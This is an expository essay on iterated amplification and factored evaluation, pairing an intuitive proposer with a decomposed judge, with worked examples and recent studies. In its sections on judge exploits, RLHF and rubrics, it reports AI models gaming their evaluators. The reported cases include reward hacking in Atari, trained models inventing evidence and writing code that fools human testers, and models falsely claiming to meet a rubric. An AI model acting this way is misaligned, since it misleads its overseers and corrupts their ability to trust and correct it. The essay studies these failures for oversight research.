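# Amplification with an intuitive proposer and a decomposed evaluator

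## Amplification, and the problem of steps that cannot be broken down

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large or too intricate for a person to perform or grade unaided. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed it as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a working implementation. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer the easier ones, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. The hope is that, over many rounds, the model will progress from questions a person could have answered to questions nobody could.

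Such a method is needed because models learn from a training signal, a measure of how well they did. In Go, a program can compute the signal. For sorting photographs, a person can supply the right label. Nobody can write down the rule for driving well, but a person can still watch and give a grade. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks where none of these approaches works, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system.

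In one of their examples, a city has to choose between two public transport plans. Each plan is several hundred pages long, so one reader's verdict would be shallow, and a model trained to copy it would be no better. The city could train the model on how plans turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. It could also use a quicker substitute, such as riders' reported satisfaction, but a model optimized hard enough for high ratings may find ways to raise them without improving the buses.

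The problem has become more pressing since 2018. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe that each generation of models produces longer and more complex work, and that the person who checks it "is fast becoming the weak link".

### One round, in order

A round begins with a question, here "Which of the two plans is better for the city?" The person, H, asks a smaller question, perhaps how useful each plan would be to riders, and a copy of the current model, X, answers. H reads the answer, then asks what each plan would cost and what could go wrong with it. After a fixed number of exchanges, H weighs the answers and writes a verdict. This half of the round is the amplification. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the combined system of H and the copies of X, which can do more than H or X alone.

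The other half is distillation. The trainers collect many questions paired with the amplified system's answers, and they train X to produce those answers directly, without helpers or subquestions. X then approximates the whole team but runs much faster. In the next round, H's helpers are copies of the improved X, so H can give them bigger pieces. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to choose subquestions and combine subanswers as H does, and this model produces most of the training data.

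At first X answers at random and is no help. H can still answer some small questions alone, such as how often a bus runs according to its timetable, and X learns to copy those answers. With a helper that can read timetables, H can compare two routes. Once X has learned to compare routes, H can ask it about whole districts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) names two assumptions behind this process: a person can identify the smaller parts that make up a piece of the task, and can do the smallest pieces. The splitting does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from.

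H also supplies the values. No formula exists in advance for weighing a faster commute for many people against a lost bus stop for a few. H makes that judgment when combining the answers, and X is supposed to learn from how H does it.

The 2018 experiments tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hard-coded program in H's place. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues said clearly that this gave no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. Some later systems also have the model do the splitting. *J-Zero* (2026), a self-training scheme, prompts a model to break a task into three to five simpler subtasks and then merge the solved pieces into one answer. This keeps the decomposition but removes the person from both steps, whereas in the original design H's way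 of combining answers defined a good answer.

### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

If the training worked perfectly and could run for any number of rounds, it would approach an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This amounts to an endless tree of people, each of whom works on one question and can pass further questions to people below. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful because it separates the worry about whether training can reproduce the tree's answers from the worry about whether those answers would be worth reproducing.

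*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, turns the second worry into a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer at once. The copies add 25 hours of work. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, and each of those has 100 more, the bottom layer alone has a million workers. Together they do 250,000 hours of work, or about 125 years of full-time employment, though nobody in the tree thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes.

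Ought calls this kind of thinking factored cognition. People who do not know the big picture do many small, mostly independent tasks, which together produce something sophisticated. The factored cognition hypothesis is that any thinking that matters can be done through enough of these tasks, if they are well arranged. Ought left open which tasks, if any, could not be done this way.

Christiano and colleagues' main evidence for amplification is that organisations often outperform individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to organise than employees, since they have no office politics and can work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a transport authority's staff have spent years on the job and overhear each other's problems, and the people in the tree have done neither. A helper can estimate the cost of a tunnel without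 seeing the rest of the plan. But suppose the tunnel is cheap because it goes around a site where, three hundred pages later, the plan puts a new hospital that will need a station. Nobody in the tree will notice the problem unless somebody thinks to ask a question that involves both pages.

### Answers that arrive whole

Now suppose a veteran planner looks at the map for a few seconds and correctly predicts that the northern interchange will jam every weekday morning. When a colleague asks how she knows, she can only say that it looks wrong. Her judgement has no visible steps, so it gives H nothing to hand to a helper.

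The essay *Intuition*, part of a series on factored cognition, quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah making this objection using the example of the mathematician Ramanujan, who could produce an answer without being able to say where it came from. The essay argues that such cases are less special than they seem. Someone who catches a ball has no access to the calculation that put their hand in the right place, and someone who reads "8 × 5" thinks of 40 without noticing how they got it. On this view, all thinking consists of steps whose inner workings are hidden, and people say "intuition" when they cannot explain the result afterwards. The essay calls these steps "primitives", and an expert has bigger ones than a beginner.

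This makes the difficulty worse for amplification, because a tree of people can divide work only down to the primitives its members already have. Primitives like the planner's come from talent and years of seeing cases, so a worker can't acquire them in 15 minutes. The designers could put the veteran planner herself in H's place. The tree could then judge interchanges as she does, but it couldn't develop the same kind of skill for anything she hasn't already learned to recognize.

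The tree could still find the jam by simulating the morning's passengers one train at a time, slowly reaching the planner's conclusion. A slow procedure like this can sometimes replace an insight, meaning the idea that makes a solution findable, but nobody knows how often, or how much extra work it would take. Christiano and colleagues expected that splitting up interesting problems would often be much less efficient than considering them whole. They saw it as an advantage that the distilled model need not reproduce the splitting and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as one piece. Such shortcuts help with speed but do less to widen the range of what the model can find, because X learns by copying the amplified system's answers. If X found a better plan than the team's, the training would count it as an error.

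### Guess whole, judge in parts

In the proposed workaround, a trained model called the proposer produces a candidate answer by any means it has, including ones that nobody can inspect or explain. The broken-down process becomes the evaluator and only judges the candidate. Christiano and colleagues already suspected that many important applications would work like this, with the amplified system giving X a reward to maximise instead of answers to copy. This is called approval-based training.

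Searching for a plan and judging one break down into different questions. To invent a transit plan, the agents in a tree must ask where new lines might go and which of the countless combinations deserve a closer look, and the hard part may be thinking of the one question that leads to the good plan. To judge a plan they have been given, they can ask whether the passenger forecast agrees with the census, what similar tunnels cost elsewhere, and what the strongest objection to the plan would be. They can do this even if none of them could have come up with the plan.

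Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports a change of this kind in the organisation's research. Its early experiments were in "factored generation", in which participants split up a task to complete it. In March 2019 it switched to "factored evaluation", in which they split up only the work of deciding which of two answers was better. Ought reasoned that if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, it is wasteful to rebuild their ability out of small steps. It also held that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, though other researchers dispute this claim. Its technical reason was that a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of how far off it is. A demonstration does not contain this measure, whereas an evaluation directly shows which of two attempts is better.

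Ought's last reason was that generation needed enormous trees of work for any interesting task. Evaluation turned out to have the same problem. One tree of questions about a single text ran for more than two months and took 195 assignments by 22 participants, who never reached a verdict on the question at the top.

In a 2019 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gave the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has not read the article about the project must choose between two plausible answers: it could have worked if commanders had not opposed it, or it was hopeless from the start. One answer comes from someone trying to help and the other from someone trying to deceive. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and is told that a television programme built a boat from the material.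 The strength of that argument depends on the boat's size, so the judge next asks whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. The candidate answers to this question include quotations from the article, one of which shows that the makers doubted it. The judge can then choose correctly while knowing almost nothing about ships or ice.

This case is easy because the chain of questions ends in a text that contains the answer. A transit plan is harder to evaluate because no document establishes that it is good. Some of the plan's claims can be looked up, but others rest on forecasts or on judgements like the veteran planner's, so the chain may end at a question that no one in the tree can answer by looking it up.

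Recent results on divided judging are also mixed. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had an AI judge grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against a checklist of 116 criteria. When one run of the judge graded every criterion, its agreement with human experts was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.79 when separate runs graded smaller groups of criteria, and giving the single run the same total budget did not improve its agreement. This supports dividing the judging, but every run still saw the whole submission, and the checklist already existed, whereas much of the work of judging a transit plan is knowing what belongs on the list.

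Shi and colleagues tried something closer to the original idea with human raters, on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. In one condition, a model split each question into subtasks, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Three-person committees were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on the questions the model itself got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is needed for, they were 21.8% accurate with help and 36.2% without. The comparison does not prove that the subtasks caused the drop, but in one of the eight datasets the model had filled in 96% of them, so the raters there were mostly reviewing its answers. Who answers the subtasks matters at least as much as whether the question is split.

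Three questions decide how far a trained proposer and a broken-down evaluator can go.

1. Is judging enough for oversight? The city may need more than a verdict on the plans it receives. If every plan the proposer offers is mediocre, or if it holds back the best one, an evaluator that only compares candidates may never find out.
2. Can someone judge a new argument without rebuilding the insight behind it? Checking a cost estimate does not require the planner's eye. Checking her claim about the interchange might, and then the difficulty that the design was meant to avoid returns on the evaluator's side.
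3. How hard is it to find the flaw in a bad answer? A plan can be sound on 299 pages and ruinous on one. The evaluator has to reach that page, and a proposer whose reward depends on approval has no reason to point to it.

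## Training a model to satisfy an amplified judge

In 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, in which someone thinks about a problem for hours or years until a new solution suddenly comes to mind. Dai guessed that during this time the brain builds ways of looking at the problem that guide its search towards promising solutions. But people cannot observe these rules of thumb, so H cannot turn them into subquestions. A team without them would have to try every possible answer, which would take far too long for most interesting problems.

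Christiano answered with the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero cannot explore every continuation of a game either. It explores a few and trains a neural network to predict quickly what that search would conclude. The next search uses the network to judge the positions where it stops, so it effectively covers more moves ahead. Christiano argued that amplification has the same structure, with the team of copies doing the searching and distillation doing the training. If a program can learn to be creative through trial and error, amplification should be able to produce creativity too. He thought the harder problem was to search that widely without finding answers that work against the people who asked.

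### Searching small problems first

William Saunders, who joined the discussion, described how the analogy might work on a toy problem. A team receives an input, t, and must find a string of 0s and 1s that, together with t, passes some test. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. There are about a million 20-bit strings, few enough for the team to try them all. The distilled model learns from these searches which beginnings don't lead to a passing string. Its copies can then skip those beginnings when the team moves on to longer strings, and the next model learns from the longer searches. If each round saves enough work, the team never has to search the longer strings exhaustively.

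Dai replied with a case where the learning does not carry over. Suppose the model learns that the first bit of the answer almost always matches the parity of t, so it is 1 when t contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. This halves the work of finding a 20-bit string. To find a 21-bit string, the copy at the top, which can only hand out 20-bit searches, asks one helper for a string that begins with 0 and another for a string that begins with 1. The first bit is already fixed for each helper, so the rule is useless and each searches about a million candidates for the other 20 bits. Together they try two million, as many as if the model had learned nothing. Checking the parity of t would have saved half of that, but the rule is stored in the network, where the copy at the top cannot read it.

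Saunders proposed first asking, before the split, how likely a string is to work if it begins with 0 and if it begins with 1. A trained model could answer this well by using the parity rule, even though nobody has stated the rule. Dai objected that this helps only if the designers foresee what form the rule will take. The model might instead have learned a complicated procedure that turns t into a list of good guesses, and asking how strings begin would not reveal it. Saunders thought the team might need only enough of the rules to keep going, and that a capable enough network might apply its procedure to longer strings directly. He was not sure this solved the problem, and nobody in the discussion showed that it did.

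His extra question makes some use of a skill nobody can explain, because answering it requires only the skill's result. Approval-based training applies the same idea to the whole answer.

### Two ways to train on a score

Christiano also discussed a version of amplification that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, Saunders (writing as William_S, 2019) compared this version with the imitation version to see whether the two could do different things.

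In his comparison, Y is a question and D is the set of possible answers, such as the handful of moves in a video game or every text under a hundred characters. The current model, $M_1$, assigns each answer X to Y a probability $p(X)$ and samples its answers from that distribution. The amplified system, $M_2$, consists of many copies of $M_1$ working together. When asked "How good is answer X to Y?", it returns a number, written $M_2(X)$.

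The update that Saunders calls imitation is a search followed by copying:

1. $M_1$ answers Y. This answer is the best so far, $X^*$.
2. The trainers draw another answer X from D, and $M_2$ scores it. If X beats $X^*$, it becomes the new $X^*$. They repeat this step as often as they can afford.
3. They adjust $M_1$ in the direction $\nabla p(X^*)$, which is the change to the model's internal numbers that raises the probability of $X^*$ fastest.

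The reinforcement learning update, known as the policy gradient, has no search. $M_1$ draws a single answer X, and the trainers adjust it by

$$M_2(X)\cdot\nabla\log p(X).$$

Here $\nabla\log p(X)$ is a direction that makes the drawn answer more likely, and the score scales the step. The logarithm compensates for $M_1$ drawing some answers much more often than others. $\nabla\log p(X)$ equals $\nabla p(X)$ divided by $p(X)$, so a rare answer gets a bigger step when it is drawn. The method needs only the score and never has to calculate how the score would change if the answer changed slightly, which would be impossible with people inside $M_2$.

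Suppose Y asks which of three sites, A, B or C, the city should choose for a bus depot. $M_1$ has one adjustable number for each site and converts these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. It currently gives A the highest probability, while $M_2$ ranks C first.

| Answer | Probability under $M_1$ | Score from $M_2$ | Average push from the policy gradient |
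|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.096 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.042 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.054 |

With this kind of model, $\nabla\log p(X)$ pushes the drawn answer's number up by one minus its probability and pushes every other number down by that answer's probability. If $M_1$ happens to draw C, then C's number goes up by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, A's goes down by 0.54 and B's by 0.27. If it draws A, A's number goes up too, even though A is the worst answer, but only by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A loses in the long run because its own small gains do not make up for what it loses whenever B or C comes up. Averaged over many draws, the push on each answer works out as

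$$p(X)\,\bigl(M_2(X)-\bar M\bigr),$$

where $\bar M$ is the average score of the answers $M_1$ currently gives, here 0.36. Answers that score above the average gain and the others lose. In practice trainers subtract an estimate of this average from the score before each step, so that drawing A lowers A at once.

B gains at first. But as probability moves from A to B and C, the average rises, and once it passes 0.5, B is below average and loses probability too. Only C can never fall below the average, so if training goes on long enough, almost all the probability ends up on C. Search and copying reach the same result more directly. If the trainers draw ten answers at random from the three, they miss C less than 2% of the time, and whenever they find it, they train $M_1$ towards it. Saunders concluded that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates converge on the answer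 that $M_2$ rates highest. He thought reinforcement learning would not extend amplification to a new class of tasks.

Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the search-and-copy update is not really imitation. Ordinary imitation trains $M_1$ on the answers that $M_2$ gives. If $M_2$ searches only a little, perhaps for safety, $M_1$ learns to give the answer found by that limited search, which may score well below the best one. Saunders replied that he had in mind a person who is free to do anything, including search every possible answer for the highest score. The designers could tell H to search less, but he thought it might be hard to do this without making the system less capable. Shah and Dai seem right that the update should not be called imitation, but Saunders's reply still matters because it means that a team told to find the best answer it can may end up maximising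 in the same way without any reinforcement learning.

With limited computation, the policy gradient could also be slow to find insights, because it learns only from answers that $M_1$ actually draws. If $M_1$ gave site C a one-in-a-million chance, the average update to C's probability would be tiny, and the trainers might wait a very long time to see C once. Saunders expected imitation to learn faster when human data gives the model a good start, since the model then has less exploring to do. He also expected imitation to produce fewer surprises, because it uses only processes that people demonstrated. He expected the policy gradient to do better when the human data gives a poor start or is hard to copy exactly, and he was most optimistic about mixing the two methods.

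Saunders also found that proposing and judging are hard to separate cleanly. A program that learns to choose good moves in an Atari game does not obviously become a better judge of moves, so it was unclear why $M_2$ should improve from one round to the next. His answer was that judging also involves search. To evaluate a move, $M_2$ may need the most useful fact about the move's consequences, and training can reward a model for finding more useful facts. The evaluator then depends on its own proposers, and H has to judge what they supply as well.

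### Why the designers moved to approval

Christiano and Ought later moved from imitation towards approval. Dai summarised their reasons after an email discussion with Christiano, Saunders and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. The main reason, which came from Christiano, is that an overseer can become too capable for the trained model to copy.

Suppose that after several rounds the amplified team answers the city's question with forty pages of forecasts, and that the distilled model is too small to reason that well. Training it to imitate the team's answer as closely as possible might produce forty pages with the right headings, the right tone and the wrong numbers. One line naming the better plan would be more useful, but it would do badly as an imitation because it looks nothing like the team's answer. To fix this, the designers would need a much more sophisticated measure of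 similarity, whereas a judge that gives approval can give the one-line answer a good grade.

Dai suggested that the overseer could instead simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and move to harder material until the model stops learning well. He got no reply on this point. Saunders gave two practical reasons for approval-based training. He hoped, as Ought did, that it would need smaller trees of work, and it could bring in experts who know the whole tree. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it would work. He also believed approval-based training could aim a model at the right goal, but said he had yet to argue fully why it would not fail.

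For insight, the more important difference between the two methods is what they approach if training succeeds completely. Imitation approaches HCH, the endless tree of people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that approval approaches a different tree, in which people alternate with models, each trying to win the approval of the people and models below it. If a tree of people cannot reproduce what he calls "intuitive flashes of insight", and important tasks need them, imitation will fall behind other kinds of AI. A model trained for approval could offer an idea that no person in the tree would have had. It could also offer a convincing bad idea, and if people take years to discover that such ideas are bad, the method will look better than it is.

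Hubinger notes that the designers could recover HCH by having H approve answers according to how close they are to what H would have done without seeing them. That would restore the safety argument for imitation, which has its own weaknesses. But H would also give a low grade to the veteran planner's prediction about the interchange, because H would never have made it. Allowing the model to give answers that H would not have produced permits such insights, but also gives it room to game the judge.

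At about the same time, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a relative of approval-based amplification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A user rates an AI agent's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to get high scores from the reward model. In the recursive version, the trained agent then helps the user judge the work of the next, more capable agent. If that agent writes fantasy novels, for example, helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the user could rate the novel without reading all of it. Each helper learns by the same method.

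Leike and colleagues warn that the user has to split the evaluation into parts that cover everything. If the helpers leave out some aspect of the novel, the next agent may do anything with that aspect. They suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes by the early helpers grow into large ones in later agents.

### Answers that fool the judge

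Dai objected to Saunders's comparison, arguing that the policy gradient will sooner or later find the judge's mistakes. The judge, $M_2$, is a collection of people and neural networks, and it probably rates some bad answers very highly. If training runs for long enough, $M_1$ will produce one of these answers by chance. The update then makes that answer more likely, and eventually $M_1$ gives it most of the time. Saunders agreed, and said imitation had the same problem.

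Even a good judge may not last long under this kind of pressure. Suppose a random draw has a fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of being such an exploit, so that the judge meets no trouble on 99.99% of draws. The chance that at least one exploit turns up in 50,000 draws is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.993,$$

or about 99%. After 1,000 draws it would have been under 10%, so a short test would probably have found nothing. With search and copying, one exploit is enough if it scores higher than every honest answer, because the search keeps the top scorer and throws the rest away. With the policy gradient the chance does not stay fixed. Each time the model draws the exploit, training makes it more likely to draw it again.

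Saunders had two hopes. The first is that $M_2$ can spend more effort on each answer as the number of samples grows. This assumes that, for every exploit, some finite amount of effort is enough for $M_2$ to always reject it. The chance of an exploit per sample must also fall quickly. If it only halves each time the number of samples doubles, every doubling adds the same expected number of exploits, and with enough samples one will still get through. The second hope is that $M_2$ can reject anything doubtful, even if it loses some good answers. If this reduced the chance of an exploit to one in a million per sample, 50,000 samples would produce one only about 5% of the time. But answers based on unfamiliar insights are likely to look doubtful too.

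Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilization, in which the system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the answers the model would normally give, as ranked by the judge. If an exploit makes up at most a hundredth of that group, the system picks it at most 1% of the time, even if the judge ranks it first. The drawback is that a brilliant answer that is just as rare is also picked at most 1% of the time. Saunders similarly suggested limiting how far training can move the model from what people first demonstrated.

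Saunders himself presented his two hopes as something still to be worked out, and the exchange contains no procedure for achieving either. Quantilization has a bound, but using it requires some idea of how rare exploits are, and nobody can list the mistakes of a judge made of people and neural networks.

Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment without any such protection. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Leike and colleagues propose collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can notice exploits and correct them. This works if people can recognise the exploits. They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a loophole from a creative solution, such as move 37 by the Go program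 AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour. A judge who does not understand why an answer works may have the same trouble.

### What happened to human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. A reward model learns from people's ratings, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with it. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People with access to the passage had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another, people had ten minutes to test a program that a model had written.

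Training raised people's approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the work more correct. On reading questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before and 65% after. With a more general reward model, this share rose from 47% to 70%, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models got better at inventing evidence that looked relevant, and their arguments were more consistent. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the human judges wrote but failed the full set. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people much less when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

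Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026) that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a findable answer. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model could only learn to sound right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both the model and the reward model the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. The hacking was also absent when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, although accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference.

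They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's side defended the missing text as realistic, since a busy person cannot check a long article either. The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbot training. They are better evidence about informed oversight, the problem of a judge who cannot see what the proposer has seen, although here the proposer had not seen much either.

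*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared models before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplaces, it also made the models use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

### Rubrics and checklists

Since 2025 many developers have given the judge a list. A rubric, or checklist, breaks "Is this a good answer?" into separate criteria for the particular question, and an AI judge marks each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

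$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A medical answer that tells the patient to seek urgent care (essential) and is brief (optional), but does not name the likely cause (important), would earn 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

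This is a very flat form of factored evaluation, with only one layer of parts and no way for the judge of a part to ask subquestions. The judge is also usually an AI model, often a bigger one than the model being trained, whereas amplification was meant for cases where no stronger judge exists.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, describe a complete method of this kind:

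1. Several small models answer each of 130,000 real user requests, some well and some badly. A large model looks at the answers, writes down the ways an answer could fail as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
2. The model in training writes two answers to each request.
3. The large model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times and takes the average. If a program can check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's verdict counts as well.
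4. The trainers combine the item scores into a weighted average for each answer. They keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and train the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

The trained model improved on all five tests. On FollowBench, it met every constraint in a request 75.3% of the time, up from 71.4%. When the same large model judged without a checklist, again with 25 scores per answer, training on its scores lowered the FollowBench result to 70.3%, so the gain on that test came from the checklist itself. On a test of general helpfulness, a conventional reward model did much better than the checklist method. Grading 130,000 pairs took about four days on eight high-end processors.

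It is less clear that the judge should mark the items separately. Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score out of ten. This gave the best results overall, with gains of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric on a medical test called HealthBench. The criteria seem to help even when the judge combines them in its own way. Good criteria depend on already having a good answer. When a model wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer, training led to a score of 35.9% on a set of HealthBench questions. Without reference answers, which don't exist for problems nobody has solved, the score was 32.0%, still better than the 23.9% from a judge with no rubric.

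Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this kind of training goes wrong. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three of the best models check the judge's marks. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for. With the weak judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, counted things the answer had only implied, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

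Models also learn to say things that raise the judge's score without improving the answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which a model increasingly claimed that its answer satisfied the rubric even when the derivation the user had asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight attempts got full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished better attempts from worse ones on those questions.

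Some remedies limit how much the model can optimize against any one rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to score well with a fixed template. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with one criterion and add another every hundred steps, always giving the newest half the weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, only has to pick which of two answers does better on a criterion. In their tests on short stories, a model trained on a fixed rubric stopped improving after a few hundred steps, even though its reward kept rising. The model trained on the changing rubric was still improving after 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

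A stronger judge or a shifting list does not help with a criterion that nobody wrote down. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. These verdicts come from AI models, not doctors, and from a single training run, but the other runs showed the same pattern.

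The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain is much easier than listing all the ways the answer could mislead someone. Viswanathan and colleagues had already seen early models write overviews of an answer instead of the answer, and they added an item to every checklist for whether the response addresses the request without unnecessary material. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training starts. With either approach, somebody has to think of the missing criterion first, much as somebody on the transit team has to think of asking about the tunnel and the hospital together.

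## A proof checked one claim at a time

A rubric for a medical answer can miss the most important criterion. Checking a mathematical proof carries less of this risk, because if every step is right and the steps lead to the theorem, there is nothing else to check. Proofs are therefore a good way to test whether people can judge an idea they could not have had themselves. Rafael Harth, whose series on factored cognition includes *Intuition*, worked through an exercise from a linear algebra textbook, which is to prove that no linear operator $T$ on $\mathbb{R}^7$ makes $T^2+T+I$ nilpotent.

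Here $\mathbb{R}^7$ is the set of all lists of seven real numbers, and each list is a vector. A linear operator is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and preserves addition and scaling, so doubling the input doubles the output. $T^2$ means applying $T$ twice, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, so $T^2+T+I$ turns a vector $v$ into $T(T(v))+T(v)+v$. An operator is nilpotent if applying it some fixed number of times turns every vector into zero.

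The proof follows a single vector. An eigenvector of $T$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $T$ merely multiplies by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, so that $Tv=\lambda v$. Every linear operator on a real space of odd dimension has at least one real eigenvalue. Seven is odd, so $T$ has one, and

$$(T^2+T+I)v=(\lambda^2+\lambda+1)v=\Bigl(\bigl(\lambda+\tfrac12\bigr)^2+\tfrac34\Bigr)v.$$

A square is never negative, so the number multiplying $v$, which Harth calls $\alpha$, is at least 3/4. Applying the operator $k$ times multiplies $v$ by $\alpha^k$, which is also nonzero, so the result is never zero. In the worst case, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$, ten applications shrink $v$ to about 6% of its length, and further applications shrink it more.

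The hard part is thinking to use an eigenvector of $T$ when the question is about a different operator. The number seven may mislead someone looking for the proof, since it matters only because it is odd. Harth notes that 1,439,995 dimensions would work just as well. The statement is false in two dimensions. If $T$ rotates the plane by 120 degrees, then $v$, $Tv$ and $T^2v$ are evenly spaced and sum to zero, so $T^2+T+I$ sends every vector to zero.

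### Seven claims

Harth split the proof into seven claims so that a judge would have to verify only one of them, whichever one an opponent disputed.

| | Claim, as Harth posted it | What a judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T$ has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ with a nonzero eigenvector $v$ | How to look up a theorem and see that it applies |
| 2 | $(T^2+T+I)v=(\lambda^2+\lambda+1)v$ | What operators and eigenvectors are |
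| 3 | $\lambda^2+\lambda+1=(\lambda+\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac34$ | School algebra |
| 4 | Call this number $\alpha$; then $\alpha>0$ | That the square of a real number is never negative |
| 5 | Claims 2–4 imply $(T^2+T+I)v=\alpha v>0$ | How to substitute one equation into another |
| 6 | Claim 5 implies $(T^2+T+I)^kv=\alpha^kv>0$ for all $k$ | What happens when a multiplication is repeated |
| 7 | Claims 1–6 imply that $T^2+T+I$ is not nilpotent | The definition of "nilpotent" |

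If the opponent picks claim 3, the judge can settle it without knowing what a vector is. By Harth's count, only claims 2 and 7 require someone to explain the field's concepts.

Claim 1 contains the proof's key idea, and the judge can check it in a reference book. The theorem is number 5.26 in Harth's textbook, number 5.34 in the online course notes *Linear Algebra (Lecture 21)*, and an exercise about spaces "of odd degree" in a UCLA problem set. The judge therefore has to search by content and recognise the same fact in different words, which takes care but does not require seeing why anyone would think of eigenvalues here. Another exercise in the problem set is to show that a nilpotent matrix (a matrix is a grid of numbers that represents an operator) has no eigenvalue except zero. Since $\alpha$ is a nonzero eigenvalue of $T^2+T+I$, a judge who looks up this second fact can skip claim 6.

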